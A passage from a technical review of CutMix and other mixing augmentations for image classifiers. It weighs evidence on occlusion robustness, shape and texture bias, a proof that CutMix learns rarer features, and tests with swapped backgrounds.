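The first two networks get the same score because iOcclusion depends on gaps, not on how far accuracy has fallen. The third scores higher than the first although it is less robust, so a value above 1 can't mean exceptional robustness. With only 10% of the image covered, the published gaps give about 1.2 for Mixup and 1.5 for CutMix and FMix, all higher than the score of a network unaffected by the occluder.

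The fourth network performs exactly like the third on new images but scores 2.0 because its clean gap is only one point. If a slightly different test sample halved that gap, the score would double to 4.0, and with no gap the formula would divide by zero. This sensitivity hardly mattered on CIFAR-10, because the gaps all lay between 4.6 and 5.5 points and the numerators alone rank the methods in the same order. It would matter for networks trained with so much augmentation that they do about equally well on old and new images.

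The formula also doesn't reliably remove the effect of misleading edges. In the example of the cats and trucks, suppose the rectangle makes the second classifier classify every cat as a truck, in both the training and test sets. Its gap under occlusion is then zero, and so is its iOcclusion, even though the classifier doesn't depend on ears.

An experiment with random labels shows how much iOcclusion depends on memorised images. Marcu trained networks on CIFAR-10 after assigning every image a random class, so the networks could memorise the training set but only guess on new images. With half of each image covered, iOcclusion was 14.63 without mixing and 47.94 with FMix, apparently in percent, while raw test accuracy was about 10% for both. Marcu counts this in favour of iOcclusion because it reflects robustness that test accuracy doesn't. But it also means that a network can score well while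 classifying new images no better than chance. Retained accuracy with several kinds of occluder is easier to interpret, though it doesn't separate the causes of an error.

### Shuffled pictures and the use of texture

Shuffling an image's tiles breaks up an object's outline but keeps the texture inside each tile, so several researchers have also taken high accuracy on shuffled images to mean that a network relies on texture more than shape. If they are right, CutMix makes networks much more dependent on texture. Accuracy on shuffled TinyImageNet images was 13.53% without mixing, 17.81% with Mixup, 34.53% with FMix and 42.30% with CutMix.

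Marcu and Prügel-Bennett checked this against style-conflict images, which Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) introduced in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. A style-transfer program gives an object from one class the texture of another, such as a cat with the texture of a clock. A network that classifies this image as "cat" has used the shape, while one that classifies it as "clock" has used the texture.

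CutMix did not increase the use of texture on these images. On TinyImageNet the networks gave the texture's class for 26.04% of images without mixing, 23.72% with CutMix and 19.90% with FMix. They gave the shape's class for between 10.4% and 10.6% in all three cases. On ImageNet, FMix raised accuracy on shuffled images from 49.49% to 56.20%, but the texture figure barely moved, from 53.28% to 53.43%. (No CutMix network was available for that comparison.)

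The usual summary of such results is shape bias, which *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) defines as the number of correct shape answers divided by the number of correct shape and texture answers together. The TinyImageNet figures give a shape bias of 29% without mixing, 31% with CutMix and 34% with FMix. The increase with FMix comes entirely from fewer texture answers.

A better explanation for the high accuracy on shuffled images is that CutMix and FMix networks saw artificial seams in training and no longer associate them with a class. The DI index on shuffled TinyImageNet images fell from 1.28 without mixing to 0.25 with CutMix, though the first figure varied widely between runs. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett add that shuffling would not isolate texture even without the seams, because a tile may keep an entire cat's ear, which is shape. The problem also affects earlier studies that used the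 two tests as measures of the same property, such as *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021).

Style-conflict images are not a neutral standard either, because the transferred texture fills the whole picture, including the area around the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that masking this area raised the measured shape bias of one ResNet-50 from 21.4% to 66.3%. Masking the images and shrinking them to a quarter of their size raised the same network's measured shape bias to 89.1%.

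Because shape bias is a ratio, it also misses cases where a network gets better at using both shape and texture. Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity to each separately for ResNet-50 under the eight timm recipes, most of which include CutMix. Sensitivity to shape was 0.56 for the standard network and between 0.75 and 0.85 for the modern ones. Sensitivity to texture also rose, from 0.57 to between 0.60 and 0.74. The preference for shape on style-conflict images stayed near 0.2. These gains can't be credited to CutMix because the recipes differ in many other ways, but they show that training can change how a network uses shape even when its shape bias stays stable.

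### Photographs of objects that really are hidden

Testing the same networks on real occlusion is a direct way to check whether artificial patches measure robustness to it. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, built a dataset for this purpose, IRUO (Image Recognition Under Occlusion). They cropped individual objects from the frames of a video collection whose labels record whether each object is fully visible, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. IRUO has about 88,000 images in 23 classes, most of them animals. No object appears in both the training and the test images.

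Kassaw and colleagues compared 14 combinations of architecture and training method. The architectures included ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 (a convolutional network related to ResNet), the original vision transformer, DeiT and Swin. All the models had been pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on unoccluded IRUO images, adding Mixup or CutMix in some cases.

The table gives accuracy on the full test set. The last three columns are for originally unoccluded images with a black box, a zebra-striped box, or an object from another photograph pasted in, hiding more than half of the target object.

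| Network and augmentation | Nothing hidden | Real, up to half | Real, over half | Black box | Zebra box | Pasted object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 66.5% | 49.6% | 57.4% | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 + Mixup | 79.3% | 65.5% | 49.0% | 54.8% | 35.7% | 52.3% |
| ResNeXt-50 + CutMix | 78.5% | 64.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 48.4% | 54.5% |
| DeiT | 86.2% | 72.9% | 57.4% | 74.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
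| DeiT + Mixup | 86.8% | 72.8% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 41.1% | 73.6% |
| DeiT + CutMix | 86.3% | 72.9% | 56.7% | 76.6% | 35.7% | 74.0% |
| Swin | 89.1% | 75.1% | 59.4% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 69.8% |
| Swin + Mixup | 89.4% | 76.0% | 59.7% | 78.9% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| Swin + CutMix | 88.5% | 74.4% | 58.1% | 78.0% | 73.1% | 72.6% |

CutMix did not help with real occlusion in any of the three architectures. When more than half of the object was hidden, ResNeXt retained 61% of its clean accuracy with or without CutMix. For DeiT and Swin, CutMix lowered the share of clean accuracy retained by about one percentage point.

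CutMix raised ResNeXt's accuracy by 3.5 points with pasted objects and by almost 22 points with zebra boxes, but its accuracy on objects behind real occluders fell by 1.6 points. A researcher who tested only with zebra boxes would wrongly conclude that CutMix makes this network far more robust to real occlusion.

The study is good evidence that adding CutMix during fine-tuning does little for real occlusion, but weaker evidence about training with CutMix from the start. ResNeXt gained nothing with black boxes either, although the original experiments found a large benefit for ResNet-50 on images partly covered by a black square. The difference may be due to how the networks were trained. Here CutMix was used only in fine-tuning, which lasted at most 50 epochs and started from networks that already classified well. If DeiT and Swin came with weights from their standard recipes, they had already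 been trained with CutMix, and their results without augmentation also reflect it.

The columns also differ in more than the occluder. The real occlusions come from different video frames than the unoccluded pictures, and crowded scenes may contain smaller or more blurred objects. The occluder is often another animal, perhaps of the same species, and the dataset doesn't record when this happens.

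To estimate how much accuracy is inevitably lost when information is missing, Kassaw and colleagues asked 20 people to classify 200 images each from a subset of 552 that had no very small or blurred objects. After they excluded the two weakest participants, human accuracy was 94.7% with nothing hidden, 86.2% with up to half hidden and 80.0% with more than half hidden. On the same images, Swin with Mixup, the best network, reached 94.0%, 83.7% and 77.2%, and Swin with CutMix reached 92.9%, 81.5% and 75.5%.

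Each level has only 184 images, so sampling error is about three points for the networks, and the gap between people and the best network is no larger than that. Real occluders reduce people's accuracy almost as much as the networks', which suggests that much of the drop is unavoidable.

### Whether real and artificial occluders rank networks alike

Kassaw and colleagues tested whether artificial occlusion can at least show which of two networks is better. They ranked the 14 combinations separately for real occluders and for five artificial ones: white, black, noisy and zebra-striped boxes, and pasted objects. A Friedman test, which checks whether several rankings agree more than expected by chance, gave p-values below 0.00000001 at both levels of occlusion. They concluded that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute when comparing networks.

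That conclusion is too broad to answer the question about augmentation. The test rejects the hypothesis that all six rankings are random, but five of the six come from artificial occluders, and those five could match one another without matching the real one. Comparing each with the real ranking gives a more mixed result. For objects more than half hidden, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones) is about 0.95 for black boxes, 0.81 for pasted objects and 0.63 for zebra boxes.

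Most of the agreement comes from large differences between architectures. Swin and DeiT beat ResNeXt by several points with almost any occluder, so nearly any test will rank them correctly. CutMix has a much smaller effect on a single architecture, and whether it improves the ranking depends on the occluder. When real occluders hide more than half of the object, ResNeXt ranks seventh without CutMix and ninth with it. CutMix instead raises ResNeXt from ninth to seventh with pasted objects, and from eleventh to fourth with zebra boxes.

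Tests with artificial occluders can badly misjudge an architecture's robustness to real occlusion. The original vision transformer ranked eighth, with 65.9% accuracy, when real occluders hid up to half of the object. It ranked last with every artificial occluder, and its accuracy fell to 41.1% with white boxes.

Researchers still build occlusion tests from composed images so that they can control exactly what is hidden. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, made 1,365 such images to test models that answer questions about pictures. They layered the objects so that the scenes make sense. Layering the objects this way avoids out-of-place rectangular patches, but doesn't by itself show that the results apply to photographs.

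### Colour and texture of the occluder

The zebra boxes suggest that the surface of an occluder can matter as much as its size. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) isolated the effect of colour by laying stripes over 80 ImageNet pictures and changing only the stripes' colour. The stripes were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the scene behind it. Older convolutional networks, including ResNet, did worst with black stripes and best with scene-coloured ones.

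People showed the opposite pattern, though weakly. When 165 participants judged whether two briefly shown objects were of the same kind, they were right 87.4% of the time with black stripes and 85.5% with scene-coloured ones. Two of the three vision transformers also did slightly worse with the scene's colours, while the third, Swin, behaved like the convolutional networks. The results for individual networks are uncertain because the test used only 80 pictures, but they give a reason to doubt that black is a neutral choice.

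In the same paper, King and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on TinyImageNet with black Cutout squares, with squares in a colour taken from each image, or with neither. They then tested all three versions on images with coloured squares. Retained accuracy was 94.0% without Cutout, 93.6% with black Cutout and 98.3% with coloured Cutout. Training with black squares gave no protection against squares of another colour. The squares covered only a sixteenth of the image, so there was little accuracy to recover, but the result suggests that familiarity with black squares may explain part of Cutout's large gain in 2019.

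Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, separate the effect of missing information from the distraction of a textured surface. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a large vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, to distinguish 196 car models. They then covered up to 90% of each picture with irregular shapes filled with either plain grey or cut-outs of vegetation, smoke or rubble. The same shapes hide the same pixels, so any further loss of accuracy with a textured filling must come from the texture. Vegetation and rubble reduced accuracy much more than grey did, with smoke in between. Maps of the regions that influenced the network's answer showed that it relied on the visible parts of the car when the occluder was grey, but often on the occluder itself when it was textured.

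OASIC first compares the picture with a few unobstructed reference images, using a program that detects unusual image regions, and marks what doesn't belong to a car. It then paints the marked area grey. Finally, it estimates how much of the picture is covered and uses that estimate to choose one of several classifiers, each fine-tuned with grey patches up to a different maximum size.

Gijzen and colleagues summarised accuracy over all levels of cover as the area under a curve. OASIC raised this area by 23.7 points compared with fine-tuning on unobstructed cars, and by 18.5 compared with fine-tuning on cars behind vegetation. The second comparison is more relevant to cut-and-mix augmentation, which also leaves the foreign texture in the training picture. But the study did not test CutMix, and its occluders were again artificial. The detection step also becomes unreliable under heavy cover,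 where it is most needed. For vegetation, the score for separating covered from visible pixels fell from 96 at 20% cover to 67 at 80%, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

### Large pretrained models and finely divided occluders

Solid boxes leave out a common kind of real occlusion, in which leaves, wire or rain break the view into small pieces. Kassaw and colleagues compared Swin with people on pictures behind grey boxes, grids and slanted lines. When solid boxes covered much of the picture, Swin was almost as accurate as the participants. Grids and lines widened the gap by about nine points at the heaviest level of cover. In a second test, scattered squares of 4×4 pixels or smaller lowered Swin's accuracy relative to people's more than larger squares covering the same total area did. Swin's patches measure 4×4 pixels, so small occluders may contaminate many patches, while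 large ones would remove some and leave the rest intact. Only five people took part in each comparison, with 50 images each.

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, found a similar pattern in CLIP, a family of models that learn from pictures with captions and classify an image by comparing it with written class names. They covered photographs of 18 kinds of military vehicle with grey, either in large connected areas or in fine patterns resembling snow and rain. Their measure is retained accuracy averaged over all levels of cover from 0 to 100%.

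For a large recent model of this type, the average was 79% when a grey area slid across the picture from one side, and 60% with snow. Architecture mattered little for the sliding area but a great deal for fine patterns such as snow. In snow, a CLIP model built on ResNet retained 38% of its clean accuracy and one built on a vision transformer retained 60%, although both had a clean accuracy of 34.8%. Larger models did better still. The test set had only about 30 pictures per class and each test ran once, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

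*Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026) reports that a CLIP vision transformer failed to name the object once fine fragments covered more than 30% of the image. After a program reconstructed the hidden parts from other frames of the video, the same model made no errors with up to 90% of the image covered. The frames together contained enough information to identify the object, but a classifier that receives one image at a time could not use it.

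A model's pretraining also seems to matter. *PoseBench* (2026) compares several families of pretrained models on real photographs, some of which show a quarter or less of the object's surface. DINOv2's performance fell the least, while vision transformers trained on labelled images were among the models whose performance fell the most. However, the task was to find pictures of objects in the same pose, so the ranking may not hold for classifying objects.

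These studies did not vary CutMix, and fine-tuning with any method can change how robust a model is. When van Woerden and colleagues trained only a new final layer for a CLIP model, its clean accuracy on the vehicles rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but the average share of that accuracy it kept in snow fell from 54% to 36%. They describe this as a loss of robustness, although average accuracy in snow rose slightly, from about 30% to 32%.

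## A proof that CutMix makes a network learn rarer features

Neither the occlusion tests nor the localisation maps settled whether CutMix makes a network learn more parts of an object or only gets it used to pasted rectangles. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, approached the question mathematically. They proved that, for a simple kind of artificial image and a very small network, Cutout teaches features that plain training misses, and CutMix teaches still rarer ones. (Chulhee Yun, the second author, is not the Sangdoo Yun who led the CutMix paper.)

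### The artificial images and the network

Each artificial image has one of two labels, y = +1 or y = −1, and consists of P patches. Each patch is a list of d numbers. The patches are of three kinds:

- One patch holds a feature, a pattern that identifies the class. Each class has several features, and feature k appears in a share ρk of the class's images.
- One patch holds strong noise, which is unrelated to the label. It also contains a faint copy of the most common feature of one of the two classes, chosen at random.
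- The remaining P − 2 patches hold weak noise.

Oh and Yun call the two kinds of noise "dominant" and "background". All features have the same strength and differ only in how often they occur.

As an illustration, imagine 100 pictures of cats with eight patches each. In 80 of them one patch shows the cat's face, in 15 only a tail is visible, and in 5 only a paw. Another patch shows part of a boldly patterned rug, different in every picture, and the other six show plain wall. A matching set of 100 dog pictures has the same proportions of dog faces, tails and paws. The face is then a common feature, the tail a rare one and the paw an extremely rare one. (The proof needs far more images than this, because even an extremely rare feature must appear in many more than √n of the n training images.)

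The network has two filters, w₁ and w₋₁, and applies both to every patch:

f(X) = Σp φ(⟨w₁, xp⟩) − Σp φ(⟨w₋₁, xp⟩)

Here xp is patch p, and ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the filter and the patch. The function φ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The network outputs a positive number for "cat" and a negative number for "dog".

The network is convolutional in that it uses the same filters at every position, but its patches don't overlap. No filter covers both sides of a seam, and each patch adds to the output independently of the others. The model therefore leaves out the misleading edges that complicated the occlusion tests.

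### Three training losses

All three methods start from the logistic loss, ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^−z), where z = y·f(X) is positive when the network's answer is correct.

Plain training minimises the average of ℓ(y·f(X)) over the training images. Cutout blanks a fixed number C of the P patches, fewer than half, and averages the loss over every possible choice of C patches.

CutMix takes a set S of patches from image i and the rest from image j. If |S| is the number of patches in S, the loss for the mixed image is

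(|S|/P)·ℓ(yi·f) + (1 − |S|/P)·ℓ(yj·f)

The number of patches taken from image i is equally likely to be anything from 0 to P. The patches can come from anywhere in the image and don't have to form a rectangle.

### What the theorems state

The theorems hold with high probability when d is large enough. Each method reaches a point where the network classifies every training image correctly. The methods differ in their accuracy on new images, shown here with the values for the cats and dogs:

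| Training | Features learned | Accuracy on new images | With shares of 80%, 15% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Common | 1 − ½ × (total share of rare and extremely rare features) | 90% |
| Cutout | Common and rare | 1 − ½ × (total share of extremely rare features) | 97.5% |
| CutMix | All | Almost 1 | Almost 100% |

The factor of ½ appears because the network guesses when it hasn't learned the feature in an image, and half of its guesses are right.

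For plain training and Cutout, the result holds from a certain step until the end of a very long training run, so more training doesn't help. The guarantee for CutMix is weaker in that it establishes only that training reaches a good network at some step, not that every later network is as good.

### Why plain training misses the tail

During training, the network's response to a feature grows at a rate proportional to the number of images that contain it, because reducing the loss on any of those images moves the filters in the same direction. Each noise patch appears in only one image, but the response to it grows at a rate proportional to the squared length of the noise, ‖ξ‖². The response to strong noise can therefore grow faster than the response to a rare feature.

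The proof assumes the following order of learning speeds, from fastest to slowest:

common features ≫ strong noise ≫ rare features ≫ weak noise ≫ extremely rare features

In the illustration, this order is face, rug, tail, wall, paw.

With plain training, the network learns the faces first, which is enough to classify 80 of the 100 cat pictures correctly. In the other 20, its response to the rug grows faster than its response to the tail or paw, so it soon classifies each picture correctly by recognising the particular rug in it.

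Once that happens, the image almost stops influencing the filters, because its influence is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), which is 0.5 when the network favors neither class (z = 0) but only 0.0067 when z = 5. By then the network has barely begun to learn the tail, and the images it could learn the tail from have about one seventy-fifth of their original influence. Oh and Yun proved that the network doesn't catch up within the long training time they allow.

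The memorised rugs don't help with a new picture, because two independent random patterns made of many numbers are almost at right angles. With d = 2,000, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.02, so the filters hardly respond to a new rug. The strongest remaining signal is the faint copy of a cat's or dog's face hidden in the strong noise. That copy is equally likely to come from either class, so the network's answer is no better than chance.

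### What removing a noise patch changes

When Cutout blanks two of an image's eight patches, it removes the rug but leaves the tail in about 21% of the altered copies (2/8 × 6/7). The network can't classify these copies by the rug, so training on them keeps changing the filters until the network can use another feature. Only the tail and the wall remain, and the network learns the tail faster.

This doesn't work for the paw, which the network learns more slowly than even the wall's weak noise. Six patches show wall and Cutout blanks only two patches, so at least four wall patches always remain for the network to memorise.

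Blanking more patches would remove more noise, but it would also remove the feature more often. Oh and Yun link this trade-off to DeVries and Taylor's finding that accuracy falls when the Cutout square is too large.

### Why CutMix evens out the responses

CutMix needed a different kind of proof, because the network's responses to features can rise and then fall during training. Oh and Yun worked out where the loss is lowest instead of following the responses step by step. At that minimum, every patch of every training image of a class contributes the same amount to the output, whether it shows a face, a tail, a paw, a rug or a wall.

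The split label depends only on how many patches come from each image, and so does the output of a network that responds evenly to all patches. If the network relies on the face alone, its output jumps depending on whether the face is among the chosen patches, even though the label stays the same. The loss is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards, so outputs scattered around an average give a higher loss on average than the average output would. Evening out the contributions within each class therefore always lowers the loss.

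Suppose that each picture has eight patches, and that an even network adds 0.5 to its output for each cat patch and subtracts 0.5 for each dog patch, while another network uses only the faces, adding 4 for the cat's and subtracting 4 for the dog's. Both networks output +4 for a complete cat picture and −4 for a complete dog picture. If a mixture takes four patches from each picture, its label is half cat and half dog. The even network's output is then always 0, with a loss of 0.69. If the faces occupy different positions, the other network's output is +4 or −4 in three sevenths of the mixtures, and its average loss is 1.26.

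This also explains why memorising the rug no longer prevents the network from learning the paw. Some mixtures contain the paw without the rug, but their labels include a share for "cat". The network can match all these labels only if the paw contributes as much as any other patch.

The proof also has to show that training won't stop far from the lowest loss. The loss isn't convex in the filter weights, but it is convex in the patches' contributions, with a single minimum. Training can adjust these contributions almost independently through the filters, because the patterns are nearly orthogonal and φ never becomes flat. So if training nearly stops, it must be close to the minimum.

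CutMix doesn't stop memorisation, because it makes the network respond to noise as well as features. Oh and Yun warn that this could reduce performance on real images. In their model it does little harm, because the noise in a new image is unfamiliar and contributes almost nothing, but the network classifies new images by only a small margin. With eight patches and equally common classes, by the equations in the proof, each patch contributes about 0.47. The network then gives "cat" a probability of about 98% for a complete training picture of a cat, but about 61% for a new one, in which only the feature patch contributes.

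### Simulations and tests on CIFAR-10

Oh and Yun first simulated their model with 300 images of three patches each, d = 2,000, and features with shares of 80%, 15% and 5%. With plain training, the network learned only the most common features. With Cutout it also learned the 15% ones, and with CutMix it learned all three kinds about equally well. Networks with ten filters per class gave the same pattern.

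The simulation supports the predicted outcome better than the explanation for it. Its settings imply learning speeds of about 120 for a common feature, 125 for strong noise, 45 for weak noise, 22 for a rare feature and 7 or 8 for an extremely rare one. The network learns strong noise slightly faster than common features and weak noise twice as fast as rare ones, contrary to the order the proof assumes. Oh and Yun acknowledge that the settings don't match their assumptions exactly, and take the result as a sign that the analysis could extend further.

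They then trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 95.16% with plain training, 96.05% with Cutout and 96.29% with CutMix. The ranking agrees with the theorems, but the gap between Cutout and CutMix is only 24 of the 10,000 test images, which is about the size of the sampling error.

To look for rare features more directly, they trained the networks on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and tested them on the rest. They then looked up each misclassified image's C-score, a published measure of how typical an image is. Images that are harder to classify have lower scores. A network that has learned more rare features should fail mainly on the hardest images. The average C-score of the errors was 0.687 for plain training, 0.679 for Cutout and 0.670 for CutMix. The better-trained networks correctly classified some images of frogs with unusual colours.

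These differences are small and have a simpler explanation. Any improvement in a classifier tends to correct the easier errors first, which lowers the average C-score of the remaining errors. Comparing networks with equal accuracy would give stronger evidence.

In another test, Oh and Yun pasted parts of cat pictures into dog pictures and recorded the difference between the two class scores. The CutMix network's scores varied less at the extremes, as they would if it responded evenly to all patches. However, it had trained on such mixtures with split labels, so this result may reflect familiarity with them.

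### An earlier analysis of the loss

Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, had already compared Mixup and CutMix mathematically, without a model of features and noise. (This Yun is Sangdoo Yun, and he and Chun both worked on the original CutMix paper.) They showed that the loss on mixed images is approximately the ordinary loss plus penalties on how sensitive the output is to the pixels. One penalty multiplies the sensitivities to pixels j and k and weights the product by

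ajk = average of (1 − Mj)(1 − Mk)

where M is the mixing mask. For CutMix, this weight is the probability that the pasted box covers both pixels. If half of the image is replaced, the weight averages about 0.5 for neighbouring pixels and falls to zero for pixels too far apart to fit in one box. For Mixup, it is 0.25 for every pair.

This penalty is roughly the squared change in the output when mixing replaces part of the image. If the output depends on one small region, a CutMix box either covers that region or misses it. The full effect is lost half of the time, so the average squared change is 0.5 in units of the full effect squared. If the same total effect is spread evenly over the image, the box always removes half of it, and the squared change is 0.25. The penalty is therefore lower for networks that use evidence from the whole image, which agrees with the even responses in Oh and Yun's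 proof. Mixup's penalty is the same in both cases, at 0.25.

Park and colleagues' occlusion results fit this account up to a point. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it with the centre of the picture hidden. Retained accuracy is worked out from their figures:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with centre hidden | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.68% | 55.26% | 73.0% |
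| Mixup | 77.78% | 60.34% | 77.6% |
| CutMix | 78.04% | 71.51% | 91.6% |
| HMix | 78.38% | 71.13% | 90.7% |
| GMix | 78.13% | 62.76% | 80.3% |

Park and colleagues designed HMix and GMix to fall between Mixup and CutMix. HMix pastes a smaller box and blends the two images outside it, while GMix blends in the second image around a point with no sharp edge. Both penalise nearby pixels more than distant ones, yet HMix did almost as well as CutMix under occlusion and GMix was closer to Mixup, so weighting by distance can't be the whole explanation. Removing a region completely may matter more, or the box may help only because it resembles the square hidden in the test.

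The approximation is also better justified for small changes to an image than for CutMix, which replaces whole regions. Park and colleagues checked its accuracy only on a problem with two input numbers, so its accuracy for photographs is uncertain.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof supports the argument that CutMix helps with occlusion, since a network that has also learned tails can still recognise a cat when something hides its face. But it doesn't prove this, because each artificial image contains just one feature. If an occluder covers the patch containing that feature, nothing identifies the class, and the CutMix network can only guess, like any other network. A theorem about occlusion would need images with several features, some of them hidden at test time.

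In this model, the features that CutMix learns and plain training misses are rare ones. Yun and colleagues give the example of a person whose head is hidden but whose legs are visible. If most training images show legs, then legs are a common feature, and plain training should learn them too. The proof therefore gives the most support for using CutMix against occlusion when the only features left visible are ones that few training images show.

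The proof gives little reason to expect a CutMix-trained network to resist foreign patches. If someone pastes a dog's face into a picture of a cat, the contributions of the two animals roughly cancel out in the network.

Real images are also far from the conditions of the proof. In a seminar talk, Chulhee Yun said the main limitation of the artificial data is that each patch must contain very many numbers. The proof requires this count, d, to exceed the total number of patches in the training set. ImageNet has about 250 million patches of 16×16 pixels, and each contains only 768 numbers. The learning speeds raise a similar difficulty. In Oh and Yun's example settings, the speed of common features grows as d^0.4 and that of strong noise as d^0.39. Ignoring constant factors, the first would be ten times the second only when d reached 10^100.

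The model also treats everything except the feature as noise unrelated to the label. Oh and Yun's example of such noise is the background of a cat picture. In real datasets the background often predicts the class, and networks come to rely on it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes this as a widely known problem. Grass that appears mainly in pictures of cows would count as a feature of cows in this model, and CutMix would teach the network to use it along with the other features.

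## Objects on swapped backgrounds

Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, including the background. Fish usually appear in water and insects on plants, so a network that relies on those backgrounds may not recognize a fish on a kitchen table.

### The Background Challenge

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built test images to measure how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images, and called this dataset ImageNet-9. They then separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them in several ways. Other researchers use the resulting test sets under the name Background Challenge.

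| Test set | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Kept |
| Mixed-Same | Kept | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Kept | From an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Kept | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |
| Only-BG-B | Replaced by a black box | Kept |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with copies of a strip of background | Kept |

The three mixed sets take their backgrounds from Only-BG-T, so they contain no second object. The two background-only sets test how well a network can guess the class from the surroundings. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on images without objects classified about 40–50% of the original test images correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

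The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had an accuracy of 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, so its background gap is 6.0 points. The total drop from the original images is about 20 points, but 14 of those are lost even when the new background comes from the right class. Cut-out objects have rough edges and sometimes carry traces of their old background. These flaws affect both mixed sets, so comparing the two isolates the loss caused by the background's class.

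The same architecture had a gap of 14.3 points when trained only on ImageNet images from the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues couldn't fully explain the difference. Dividing the classes more finely narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding training images barely changed it. A gap measured on a network trained on ImageNet-9 therefore can't be used as an estimate for one trained on all of ImageNet.

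Individual backgrounds can do much more harm than the average gap indicates. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. More encouragingly, among networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller gaps. CutMix raises clean accuracy, so it might also narrow the gap slightly.

Training on Mixed-Rand images reduced reliance on backgrounds more than anything else Xiao and colleagues tried. It raised accuracy on the Mixed-Rand test images by 17.3 points and almost closed the gap, although accuracy on the original images fell. A Mixed-Rand image combines two photographs, as a CutMix image does, so composites can teach a network to ignore backgrounds. But Mixed-Rand cuts along the object's outline, takes only the background from the second photograph, and assigns the whole label to the object.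 CutMix cuts out a randomly placed rectangle and gives a share of the label to whatever is inside it.

### Replaced backgrounds on ImageNet

A paper about a rival method contains a direct test of CutMix on replaced backgrounds. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Mixup*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs without mixing and with five mixing methods. Besides Mixup and CutMix, they used:

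- Manifold Mixup, which blends the network's internal features instead of the pixels.
- Puzzle Mix, which estimates the importance of each region from how strongly its pixels affect the loss. It then selects and moves pieces so that important parts of both images stay visible.
- Co-Mixup, their own method, which chooses important regions from a whole group of images. It also favours smooth boundaries and variety among the mixed images, and splits the label by each source image's share of the mixture.

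The first test kept the pixels inside the object's bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the object, and replaced everything outside it with pixels from another ImageNet validation image. The second test used random noise instead of another image. The clean errors below are the published errors minus the published increases, and retained accuracy is calculated from them.

| Training | Clean error | Error, other image | Retained accuracy | Error, noise | Retained accuracy |
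|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 24.0% | 41.63% | 76.8% | 29.22% | 93.1% |
| Mixup | 22.9% | 39.41% | 78.6% | 26.29% | 95.7% |
| Manifold Mixup | 23.3% | 39.72% | 78.5% | 26.79% | 95.4% |
| CutMix | 23.0% | 46.20% | 69.9% | 27.13% | 94.7% |
| Puzzle Mix | 22.5% | 39.23% | 78.5% | 26.11% | 95.4% |
| Co-Mixup | 22.4% | 38.77% | 78.9% | 25.89% | 95.5% |

When the background was replaced with another image, CutMix was the only method that did worse than no mixing. Its error rate was about one point lower than with no mixing on clean images, but 4.6 points higher on the altered ones. Sampling error is about 0.2 points for each figure. The paper reports repeated runs only for CIFAR-100, so the variation between ImageNet runs is unknown, but it is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

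With noise around the box, however, the CutMix network lost 4.1 points, compared with 5.2 for the network trained without mixing. The main text of the paper describes this test as adding noise to the background, but the formula in its appendix replaces the background with dim noise. If the formula is right, the CutMix network does slightly better than the ordinary network when the background is missing, and does worse only when the new background contains something else.

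This interpretation depends on a single kind of noise. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and noise backgrounds, so a result can be checked on more than one neutral background. A similar check would be useful here because the colour and texture of the occluder considerably changed the results of the occlusion tests.

### Two problems with the bounding boxes

A bounding box rarely fits its object exactly. A snake lying diagonally may fill only a small part of its box, and the rest still shows the original grass or sand. The test therefore changes the background less than it appears to, and all six error rates are probably lower than they would be if the objects were cut out along their outlines.

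The other problem affects CutMix in particular. Kim and colleagues filled the area outside the box with an ordinary photograph without removing that photograph's own object. Parts of a car may therefore show on both sides of a box that contains a cow. The picture is then a test of foreign patches as well as swapped backgrounds, and it is built the same way as a CutMix training image.

As with any large foreign patch, the scoring then conflicts with the CutMix target. If the cow's box measures 140×140 pixels in a 224×224 image, it covers 39% of the picture, so a network that fits the target perfectly predicts "car", and the test counts an error. This could happen whenever the box covers less than half of the image, even if the network gives no special weight to roads or pasture. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from the label rule, but the published error rates don't show how many.

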